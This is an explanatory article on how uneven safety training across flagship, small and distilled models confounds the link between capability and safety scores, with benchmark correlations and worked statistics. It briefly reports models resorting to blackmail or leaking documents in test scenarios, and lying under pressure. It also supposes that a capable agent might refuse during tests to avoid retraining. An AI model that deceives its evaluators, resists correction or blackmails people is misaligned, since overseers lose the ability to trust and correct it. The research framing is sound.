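# Uneven safety training across flagship, small and distilled AI models

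## Model tiers, safety training and distillation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually come in families. The flagship is the most capable model in a developer's current family, and the smaller tiers are cheaper, faster and usually less capable. Safety training is uneven when the developer has put more work into the flagship's safety than into the safety of the cheaper models. Safety comparisons within such a family are hard to interpret because the flagship differs from the other models in both capability and safety training.

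### Why developers sell families

A large model costs more to run per word than a small one, and a lot of commercial work doesn't need the large one. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its GPT-5.4 family, for sorting text into categories, extracting data from documents and minor coding tasks. Small models also answer faster, which matters in products such as coding assistants. Many products now combine sizes. A large model plans a job, then hands narrow parts of it, such as searching a codebase, to several small models working in parallel. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, points out that the economics of such systems depend on how many times they call a model and whether every call needs the best one. Competition also encourages companies to offer cheaper models. When OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% in July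 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted the pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

Developers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. The mid-range GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of Astra's prices. A new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November at $8 and $40, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Those prices were still eighty times Luna's September prices.

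Smaller models are reliably cheaper, but how much less capable they are depends on the task. In OpenAI's own tests of the GPT-5.4 family, the full model scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, and nano came close with 52.4%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, the full model scored 75.0% and nano only 39.0%.

Many people use a small model without choosing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's abilities and safety tests, a mini version handles the remaining queries once a user reaches the usage limit. The small model's safety therefore matters to ordinary users as well as to programmers who choose it to save money.

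### From raw text to a released model

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a figure of about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models released in 2025. Developers can do some safety work at this stage by removing harmful material from the text before training. OpenAI used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help do this for GPT-5. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question about making a poison, it may produce a recipe or more questions about poison, because both appear in documents.

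The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on pairs of requests and good replies until it answers requests instead of continuing them. Instruction tuning alone can make the model as useful to someone with a harmful request as to anyone else.

Safety post-training is the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. The simplest method uses supervised examples: people, or another model, write replies to harmful prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Preference training works with comparisons. Raters look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, which helps with borderline requests where neither reply is simply correct. In one common version a separate reward model learns to give each reply a score *r*, so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

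P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points above B, the formula puts that chance at about 88%. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies.

A third method suits reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. The developer trains the model to work through a safety policy in that chain of thought and apply it to the request. OpenAI credits reasoning with helping its GPT-5 thinking models follow its guidelines and resist attempts to get around them. Older refusal training taught models to sort requests into allowed and forbidden ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a newer approach called safe-completions, which bases rewards on the safety of the reply. A model can then answer a question about a dangerous area of biology in general terms, without the details that would make the answer usable. OpenAI applied safe-completions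 to all the GPT-5 models, including mini and nano, but that doesn't establish how much of this training the small models received.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix or report the failures. Many attempts use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model out of its refusals. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated red-teaming for the GPT-5.6 family, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100 chip or the equivalent, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A single A100 would need about eighty years to do the same work. The programs searched for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts, and outside experts also attacked the models by hand. OpenAI doesn't say how the automated hours were divided between the flagship and the two cheaper tiers.

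Developers put deployment safeguards around the finished model. These are filters and monitors that work separately from anything the model has learned. In GPT-5.6, classifiers check for cyber and biology misuse while the model is producing its reply. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the reply, have a larger reasoning model review the conversation, and withhold anything the review finds disallowed. A flag can also trigger a review of the whole account. OpenAI warns that these safeguards will sometimes interfere with legitimate work and says their configuration varies from model to model. Two tiers could therefore be equally safe after training and still behave differently in the product. Someone who downloads Qwen3 and runs it locally gets the safety behavior the model learned in training, but none of the developer's monitoring.

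Safety work includes both training and testing, which are easily confused. Training effort is the data, compute and staff time that a developer spends on making one model safer. Testing effort is the work of finding the model's failures, which doesn't make the model safer by itself. A barely tested model can even have fewer recorded failures than a heavily tested one, just because it was tested less. Testing improves the model when the developer turns the failures into new training examples. If the developer uses them to tighten a filter instead, the product gets safer but the model doesn't change.

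### Three ways to get a small model

The most direct way to make a small model is to train it separately, with its own pre-training, instruction tuning and safety post-training. The flagship's good behaviour doesn't carry over automatically, because the two models share no weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer can reuse the flagship's refusal examples, preference data and list of known jailbreaks, but the new model still needs its own safety stage, which the developer can run in full, cut short or leave out. The same goes for red-teaming, and the small model may well make mistakes that the flagship's testers never came across.

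Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student normally still needs a pre-training run, and distillation then replaces some or all of the post-training. For example, all eight models in the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, went through pre-training on over 30 trillion tokens. The Qwen Team then gave the larger models four stages of post-training: fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, fine-tuning on a mix of data with and without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it examples to copy. The smaller models got what the team calls strong-to-weak distillation, because it gave better results than reinforcement learning and made training more efficient.

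Qwen's developers used the same recipe again for their image-reading models, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its two phases. In the off-policy phase, the teachers write responses and the student trains on them. In the on-policy phase the student writes its own responses, and training pulls the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in one common form is

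D = Σ p_student(w) × ln( p_student(w) / p_teacher(w) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next token *w*. D is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a refusal could pass from the teacher to the student. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, by starting to refuse or starting to comply. The teacher gives the refusal a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.3, so D is about 1.03. If training raises the student's probability to 0.8, D falls to about 0.04. The student now refuses most of the time, even though nobody wrote safety examples for it.

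But a student can learn refusals this way only if its distillation data includes harmful requests. A student trained only on algebra problems gets no refusals to copy, however careful its teacher is. Mathematics is a popular testing ground for distillation. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), the experiments that distil a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters focus mainly on mathematical reasoning. That is sensible for studying reasoning, but a product trained this way would lack safety training without anyone having decided to drop it. A developer can prevent this by including harmful prompts in the distillation set or adding a separate safety stage afterwards. The same risk applies to any distilled family, including the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made from its reasoning model R1. The Qwen3 team's outline of its four training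 stages names no separate safety stage. Refusal training would fit most naturally into the last stage, general reinforcement learning, which distillation replaces for the small models.

Compression starts from the finished large model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. Pruning removes weights or whole layers. In principle, the safety training does not need repeating, because the large model has already had it. But pruning can weaken a model's refusals along with its other abilities, and a pruned model often needs further training to recover. If the data for that training contains no harmful requests, the model could recover its mathematical ability without recovering its refusals. Rerunning the safety tests is the easiest step for a developer to skip, on the assumption that the compressed model is still the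 same model.

Developers can mix these routes, and a product announcement may not reveal which one they took. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), OpenAI described its methods for training GPT-6 Sol and Luna as similar to those for Astra. That description fits separate training and distillation equally well, and it doesn't indicate how much safety training each model received.

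### Counting refusals

Most of the comparisons between tiers come down to counting. A tester sends a model a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, often choosing harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Take 100 of each and two imaginary models:

| | Flagship | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 5 | 20 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85 | 75 |
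| Harmful requests answered with nothing harmful in the answer | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless requests answered | 96 | 88 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. It is 5% for the flagship and 20% for the small model, and lower is safer. Researchers use the term for plain harmful questions as well as for jailbreaks. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model turns down, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which requests it covers. On the harmful batch, the flagship refuses 85% and the small model 75%. Over all 200 requests, the rates are 44.5% and 43.5%, which makes two different models look almost identical. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, which the flagship does 4% of the time and the small model 12%. It needs to be measured too, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect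 attack success rate of zero but is useless.

The middle row of the table can group together very different behaviors. The flagship's ten answers might be safe-completions, which are careful general replies that leave out the dangerous details. The small model's five might be failed attempts to comply, with instructions too garbled to follow. A grader that looks only for harmful content will count both as safe. This can distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because a weak model can score as safe on a difficult request just by failing at it.

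Some developers publish the reverse of the attack success rate. OpenAI uses a score called "not_unsafe", the share of replies in which an automated grader finds nothing that breaks the company's policy. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.995 and the faster non-reasoning version 0.934. These scores correspond to attack success rates of 0.5% and 6.6%, a thirteenfold difference that is easy to miss in the original scores. The choice of test also matters. OpenAI's recent models score almost perfectly on its older standard set of disallowed requests, which can no longer detect small changes in safety, so the company built a harder set.

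Even if the figures in the table were real, they would not show whether the flagship's better safety score came from its ability or from the work done on it. The flagship might fulfil fewer harmful requests because it understands them better, and so detects bad intent behind polite wording. Or its developer might have trained it longer on refusals and patched more of its jailbreaks, in which case the same work would have improved the small model's score about as much.

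## The correlation between capability and safety scores

More capable models score higher on many safety tests, but the size of the gain depends on what the test measures. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared a wide range of safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability and concluded that scores on around half of them correlate strongly with it. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Scores on refusal and jailbreak tests, where unequal safety training ought to show most directly, did not correlate strongly with capability.

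### One number for capability

The main analysis covers 26 chat models with downloadable weights. Eight are Qwen1.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, and five belong to Meta's Llama series. The rest come from the Mistral, Falcon, DeepSeek, Yi, Gemma and DBRX families. The study excludes closed models, partly because some of the tests require access to a model's token probabilities. A separate analysis covers 27 base models.

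Every model took twelve capability tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others, and principal component analysis turns that overlap into a single number. The method first rescales each test so that the average model scores 0 and the spread is 1. It then finds the weights that push the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible. If z is a model's rescaled result on a test and w is that test's weight,

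capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Among the chat models, this one score accounts for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86, and the smallest Qwen1.5 model scored lowest at −7.56.

The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

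ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The twelve capability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hardly distinct from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. They also repeated the analysis with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

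| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability (chat models) | Compute (chat models) | Capability (base models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
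| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.32 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | Not fulfilling harmful requests | −0.18 | not given | −0.66 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | The same, with tricks collected from real users | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 | −0.93 |

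### Safety tests that measure ability

Scores on QuALITY and TruthfulQA can rise without anyone having worked on safety. QuALITY counts as a safety test because researchers use it in experiments on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a model gets a high score on it by reading well. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on topics where people often hold false beliefs, and a model that knows more facts will get more of them right.

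In the bias benchmark BBQ, a small difference between questions determines whether scores correlate positively or negatively with capability. In half of the benchmark, the passage leaves out the information needed to answer, so a biased model reveals its bias by guessing according to stereotypes. Scores on that half have a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, and the correlation is 0.77 because the task is reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results from the second half as a safety metric.

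The scoring rule can have the same effect. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better models and splits into two terms:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over answers, c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. Only the first term concerns calibration. Take a model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, and another that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. For a measure built from the first term alone, the figure was 0.20.

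Uneven safety training is unlikely to explain the high correlations. Base models have had no safety post-training, yet their ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores both correlate with capability at 0.70. Chat training can only have added to this existing pattern.

WMDP gives a model a worse safety score the more it knows about biology, chemistry or hacking that could help an attacker, so a strong negative correlation between capability and safety scores is close to inevitable. The correlation doesn't show that more capable models are less likely to refuse an attacker's requests.

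*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, measures a model's honesty separately from its knowledge. The team first gave a model a reason to make a false claim about some fact, for instance in a press statement, then asked neutral questions about the same fact to establish what the model believes. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief, so honest mistakes are excluded. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The team attributes the better honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, not capability alone. The scoring may exaggerate the fall in honesty, though, because MASK never counts a model as lying about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it, and weaker models probably have fewer settled beliefs.

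The same problem appears in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the two labels had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. Another, AgentHarm, consists of harmful tasks with several steps and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It may have refused the harmful tasks or tried them and failed.

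### Refusals and jailbreaks in the 2024 data

HarmBench is a collection of several hundred harmful requests. On plain requests, the correlation between capability and safety among chat models was −0.18, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly less safe. Jailbreaks made the correlation a little more negative. It was −0.31 for templates people had written and shared, −0.28 for strings of characters found by automated search, and −0.43 for prompts another language model had written and refined. The correlations with compute were all closer to zero. On the tests most relevant here, the 2024 data therefore show no positive link between capability and safety that uneven training could explain.

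The correlations are much more negative for base models, between −0.62 and −0.79 on the same four tests. Base models have had no refusal training, so the more capable ones mostly just produce better harmful answers. Chat training greatly weakened this relationship. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, which would not have changed if training had made every model safer by the same amount. So the training must have helped some models more than others, or brought their scores so close together that chance changed the order. Extra refusal training for larger models would be consistent with this, as would developers working to very different standards, regardless of model size.

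*Safetywashing* can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't control for developer, model tier or amount of safety training. Ren and colleagues came closest to a control by drawing on a range of model families, so that no single architecture would skew the results, and by analysing base and chat models separately. They wanted to know whether a safety benchmark measures anything that a capability test doesn't, and a simple correlation is enough to raise doubts about that. They also recommend rechecking benchmarks as developers adopt new training techniques, including refusal training.

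Pooling models from different developers can hide the pattern within each family. Even if every developer's large models are safer than its small ones, a few capable models with weak refusals can make the overall correlation negative. This is plausible because a Mistral model had the top capability score in the 2024 study, and when Wang and colleagues later tested 41 models with jailbreaks, Mistral-Large had the lowest safety score, 0.09 out of 1. Leaving out closed models also excluded the commercial flagships, some of which have had far more red-teaming than any small open model is likely to get.

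### Newer models

Later studies mostly found a correlation near zero, with weak evidence of a positive one on jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues combined 50 harmful prompts with three published jailbreaks, since a single jailbreak was so easy to resist that half of the models refused everything. They measured capability as the average of MMLU and GPQA results. Its correlation with jailbreak safety was 0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025. When they added newer models, for a total of 41 from twelve developers, the correlation rose to 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. This may not be a reversal of the 2024 result, because the tests and models are different, and the rise from 0.08 to 0.34 is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The work is a preprint, and Wang and colleagues call all of their analyses exploratory.

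Capability is even less closely linked to other kinds of misbehaviour. In fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak documents, the same team found that more capable models behaved somewhat worse, but the correlation shrank from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models acting as agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating based on users' votes.

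Government testers reached a similar view by attacking models directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, the institute also noticed that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. The institute counts the filters around a model as safeguards, so this evidence is more about products than training.

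*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten frontier models in ten languages, initially shows the familiar link between capability and safety, with higher MMLU accuracy correlating with a lower attack success rate (−0.47). Subtracting each model's average and each language's average reduces the correlation to −0.03. This adjustment removes all the overall differences between models, so the result can't explain why one model is safer than another, but it does suggest that being better at a language isn't what makes a model safer in it. The models scored 89.2% on MMLU in English and 87.7% in Spanish, yet attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish. Doing most safety training in English would produce a gap like that, but so might the test itself, because its prompts are tied to particular countries and the study can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

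Wang and colleagues' correlations within single developers are the figures most relevant to differences between tiers. On jailbreaks, the correlation between capability and safety was 0.64 for OpenAI (eight models), 0.67 for Anthropic (five) and 0.80 for Qwen (five). For Google, Meta and Mistral, with four models each, it was −0.40. The negative figures mean very little, since 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four models give −0.40 or lower. The positive ones are more interesting but still fragile. Anthropic's models all score close to the maximum, so their ranking may rest on very small differences. The groups also mix generations and sizes, and a newer model may be both more capable and better trained for safety simply because its developer built it later.

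## How uneven safety effort could produce the correlation

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen, the more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks better. Unequal training could produce that pattern even if capability did nothing for safety. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers give their flagships more safety training than their smaller models.
2. More safety training raises a model's safety scores.
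3. Flagships are more capable than smaller models.

If all of these hold, safety scores rise with capability even when capability itself does nothing to improve safety. Capability may still have an effect, but the correlation alone can't show whether it does.

Checking the premise about training requires records of training effort for each model, not just a total for the whole family or a statement that every tier had the same kind of training. Compute figures can also mislead, because training a 100-billion-parameter model on a set of refusal examples takes roughly ten times the compute of training a 10-billion-parameter model on the same set. A developer could therefore report ten times the effort for its flagship even if it trained both models on the same examples.

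To show that safety training raises safety scores, researchers need to vary the amount of training while holding capability constant. Experiments that separate training from model size are designed to do this. The size of the gain also matters, because if a modest amount of training already brings a small model close to a perfect score, extra work on the flagship will hardly show in the scores. A score can also rise more than safety does, for instance when the training prompts closely resemble the test.

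A company's flagship is almost by definition more capable than its smaller models, so uneven safety effort could explain a correlation within one model family. To explain a correlation across many companies, safety effort would have to rise with capability across the whole group, which is less likely. The argument is therefore better suited to differences between tiers than to pooled comparisons.

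### The size of the bias

Some algebra shows how large the false impression could be. Let S be a model's safety score, C its capability and E the training effort its developer spent on safety. Suppose that

S = a + bC + gE.

Here *a* is a constant, *b* is the change in safety from one more point of capability at the same effort, and *g* is the gain from one more unit of effort at the same capability. Now suppose effort rises in proportion to capability, so that E = dC. Substituting gives

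S = a + bC + gdC = a + (b + gd)C.

A researcher who fits a straight line to safety and capability, without data on effort, gets a slope of *b* + *gd*. The true effect of capability at fixed effort is only *b*. Statisticians call *gd* omitted-variable bias. It is zero if safety effort doesn't affect the score or doesn't vary with capability.

Three hypothetical models have capabilities (C) of 20, 50 and 80. Safety effort is 0.05C, and each unit of effort adds 8 points to a starting safety score of 60. In the first version, capability has no effect of its own on the score. In the second, each point of capability also lowers the score by 0.1.

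| | Small model | Middle model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Training effort | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Score if capability has no effect | 68 | 80 | 92 |
| The same, with effort of 2.5 for every model | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score if capability lowers safety | 66 | 75 | 84 |
| The same, with effort of 2.5 for every model | 78 | 75 | 72 |

In the first version, the scores rise by 24 points over 60 points of capability, a slope of 0.4. The whole slope comes from effort (8 × 0.05 = 0.4), and at equal effort the three models tie. The second version is more troubling because the slope is still positive, at 0.3, even though capability makes the models less safe. At equal effort, their order reverses. The rank correlation would be 1 in both versions, because the flagship comes first and the small model last.

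The bias can also hide a relationship between capability and safety. If each point of capability lowered safety by 0.4, this would exactly cancel the benefit of the extra training, and all three models would score 60. So the near-zero correlations on jailbreaks in pooled data don't show that capability is harmless. Safety training that increased with capability could be masking the strongly negative relationship among base models.

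Measuring effort wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The equations S = 60 + 8E, S = 60 + 0.4C and S = 60 + 0.2C + 4E all fit the first set of scores perfectly. Statistics can't distinguish between them because capability and effort rise in exact proportion. A model that breaks this pattern would help, such as a small model with a flagship's safety training. For capability 20 and effort 4, the effort-only equation predicts 92, the capability-only equation predicts 68, and the mixed equation predicts 80.

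The straight-line formula leaves out the possibility that more capable models learn more from the same training. Suppose instead that S = 60 + 0.1 × C × E. With no safety training, all three models score 60. With effort of 2.5 each, they score 65, 72.5 and 80. Capability then helps only by making safety training more effective, so the gap between models given equal effort depends on how much effort that is. An experiment at a single level of training could miss this.

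Two figures from Ren and colleagues give a rough idea of how the formula might apply to real models. TruthfulQA accuracy rose with capability at a slope of 30.8 among base models and 38.2 among chat models. If base models have had no relevant training, 30.8 is an estimate of *b* and the remaining 7.4, about a fifth of the chat slope, is an estimate of *gd*. These estimates are shaky because the two groups contain different models and have separately calculated capability scales, and because the steeper slope could equally mean that capable models got more out of the same chat training.

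Ren and colleagues suggest that when a worthwhile safety measure correlates strongly with capability, future models will probably score better on it anyway, so safety researchers may do better to work on other problems. This advice is sensible if the slope is mostly *b*, but if it is mostly *gd*, the improvement depends on the work that researchers would be abandoning.

### A precedent in capability tests

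Unequal training has already made some comparisons of language models on ordinary capability tests misleading. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Around that time, developers had begun mixing instruction data and material resembling test questions into pre-training. This is legitimate, but it gives a model practice at the task, which made the newer models look like better learners.

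The team couldn't retrain dozens of models from scratch, so they gave every model the same extra training before testing it. The training used roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models then shrank to half a percentage point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Older models improved far more, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

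The researchers also created the effect deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Further fine-tuning of both groups on practice data reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

This is strong evidence that unequal training can produce what looks like a difference in quality. However, it concerns knowledge and mathematics, and the false difference was between old and new models, not large and small ones. Equal training removed the newer models' advantage, but models with more pre-training compute still scored higher. We therefore can't assume that equal safety training would remove any safety advantage that larger models have.

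Copying the method for safety would mean giving every model the same refusal training before testing it. That works only if the extra training has diminishing returns. In the straight-line example, two more units of effort would add 16 points to each model and leave the gaps between them unchanged. The added training has to be heavy enough to make the earlier differences unimportant, but not so heavy that every model scores too close to perfect to be compared.

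### Confounder or mediator

Developers might give capable models more safety training for two quite different reasons, and the same correlation would mean something different in each case.

Commercial importance could explain both a model's capability and its safety training. A company expects most of its revenue and publicity to come from one product, so it spends more on making that product both capable and safe. Commercial importance is then a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them move together without either causing the other. If a minor model became more capable but no more commercially important, the company would not give it more safety training.

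Alternatively, the company might test a model, find that it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and add safety training in response. In this case, capability does cause the extra training, which raises the safety score, so effort is a mediator between capability and the score.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) explains why the difference matters for the analysis. Controlling for a variable means, roughly, comparing cases in which it has the same value. If a common cause distorts the relationship between capability and safety, researchers should control for it. If that cause is hard to measure, as commercial importance is, it can be enough to control for a variable on the path from the cause to safety. Training effort is such a variable, so comparing models with equal effort removes the distortion.

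When effort is a mediator, comparing models at equal effort removes part of the real effect. The total effect of capability on safety is *b* + *gd*, where *gd* is the part that comes through the developer's response. At equal effort, only the direct effect *b* is left. Researchers have to hold effort fixed to learn what capability does without that response, but they should not hold it fixed if they want to know what happens to safety when companies build more capable models and respond as they do now.

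The link between capability and safety can therefore be "apparent" in two senses. If a confounder is responsible, the *gd* part of the slope is not an effect of capability, and treating it as one is a mistake. With a mediator, the effect is real but depends on the company responding to dangerous capabilities. It would weaken if the company stopped doing so, perhaps to save money or release a product sooner, and nothing about the models themselves would prevent that.

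Both processes could easily happen in the same company. In the example, effort rises by 0.05 for each point of capability. Suppose 0.02 of that is a response to capability and 0.03 comes from commercial importance. Each unit of effort adds 8 points of safety, so capability's total effect is 0.16 and the confounded part is 0.24. These add up to the observed slope of 0.4, and a graph of the scores would look the same for any other split.

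Better statistics can't get around this. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be separated only on conceptual grounds. Here the useful evidence would be about how companies make decisions. A safety budget that managers set before anyone had tested the model suggests that commercial importance drove the effort, while training they added after a worrying test result suggests that they were responding to the result.

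Comparing models across companies can also make capability look worse for safety than it is, even after controlling for safety effort. Suppose a small model and a large one, from different developers, have had equal safety training. If companies normally train capable models harder, the small model's developer has trained it unusually hard for its size. That developer may care more about safety and also have cleaned its pre-training data more carefully, which would raise the small model's score in a way that the measure of effort doesn't capture. Cinelli and colleagues describe how controlling for one variable can let an unmeasured factor distort the result. Comparing models from one developer reduces this risk, and an experiment in which researchers set the training themselves avoids it.

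A shared base model is another possible common cause, besides commercial importance. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model each tested model was built on when it analyses how abilities influence one another. Doing the same for safety scores makes sense, since two chat models built on one base share its knowledge and any filtering of its training data.

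### The orthogonality thesis

People sometimes bring up the link between capability and safety in a philosophical debate about whether intelligent machines would naturally have good aims. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that they need not. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

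Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

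These are claims about which agents are possible. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Even a perfect correlation between capability and safety in today's models wouldn't refute him, just as better brakes on expensive cars wouldn't show that a fast car with bad brakes is impossible.

The correlation has more to do with the weaker, empirical idea that models tend to become safer as they become more capable, without anyone working on it. The relevant quantity is the direct effect *b*, because the *gd* part depends on what developers do, even when they do it in response to capability. If anything, a large effect of training at fixed capability fits well with Bostrom's view, because it means people can change how a model behaves without changing how intelligent it is.

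Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were better at recognising moral norms. But on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measure power-seeking and harmful choices, capability was negatively correlated with safety, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.53. For today's models, these results give little support to the idea that a more intelligent agent would behave better because it understands morality better. Bostrom also disputes that idea, arguing that even if fully grasping a moral truth did motivate an agent to act on it, an agent could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever is needed to grasp such truths. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on a general distinction between moral knowledge and moral behaviour, since each new test could turn out differently.

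None of these tests, including refusal tests, measures a final goal. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison because it has learned a narrow habit, because avoiding harm is among its aims, or because refusing helps it achieve something else. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its present goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A sufficiently capable agent with bad goals might therefore refuse during a test to avoid retraining. This possibility is theoretical, and a high refusal score doesn't make it more likely, but it means that two models with very different goals could get the same score.

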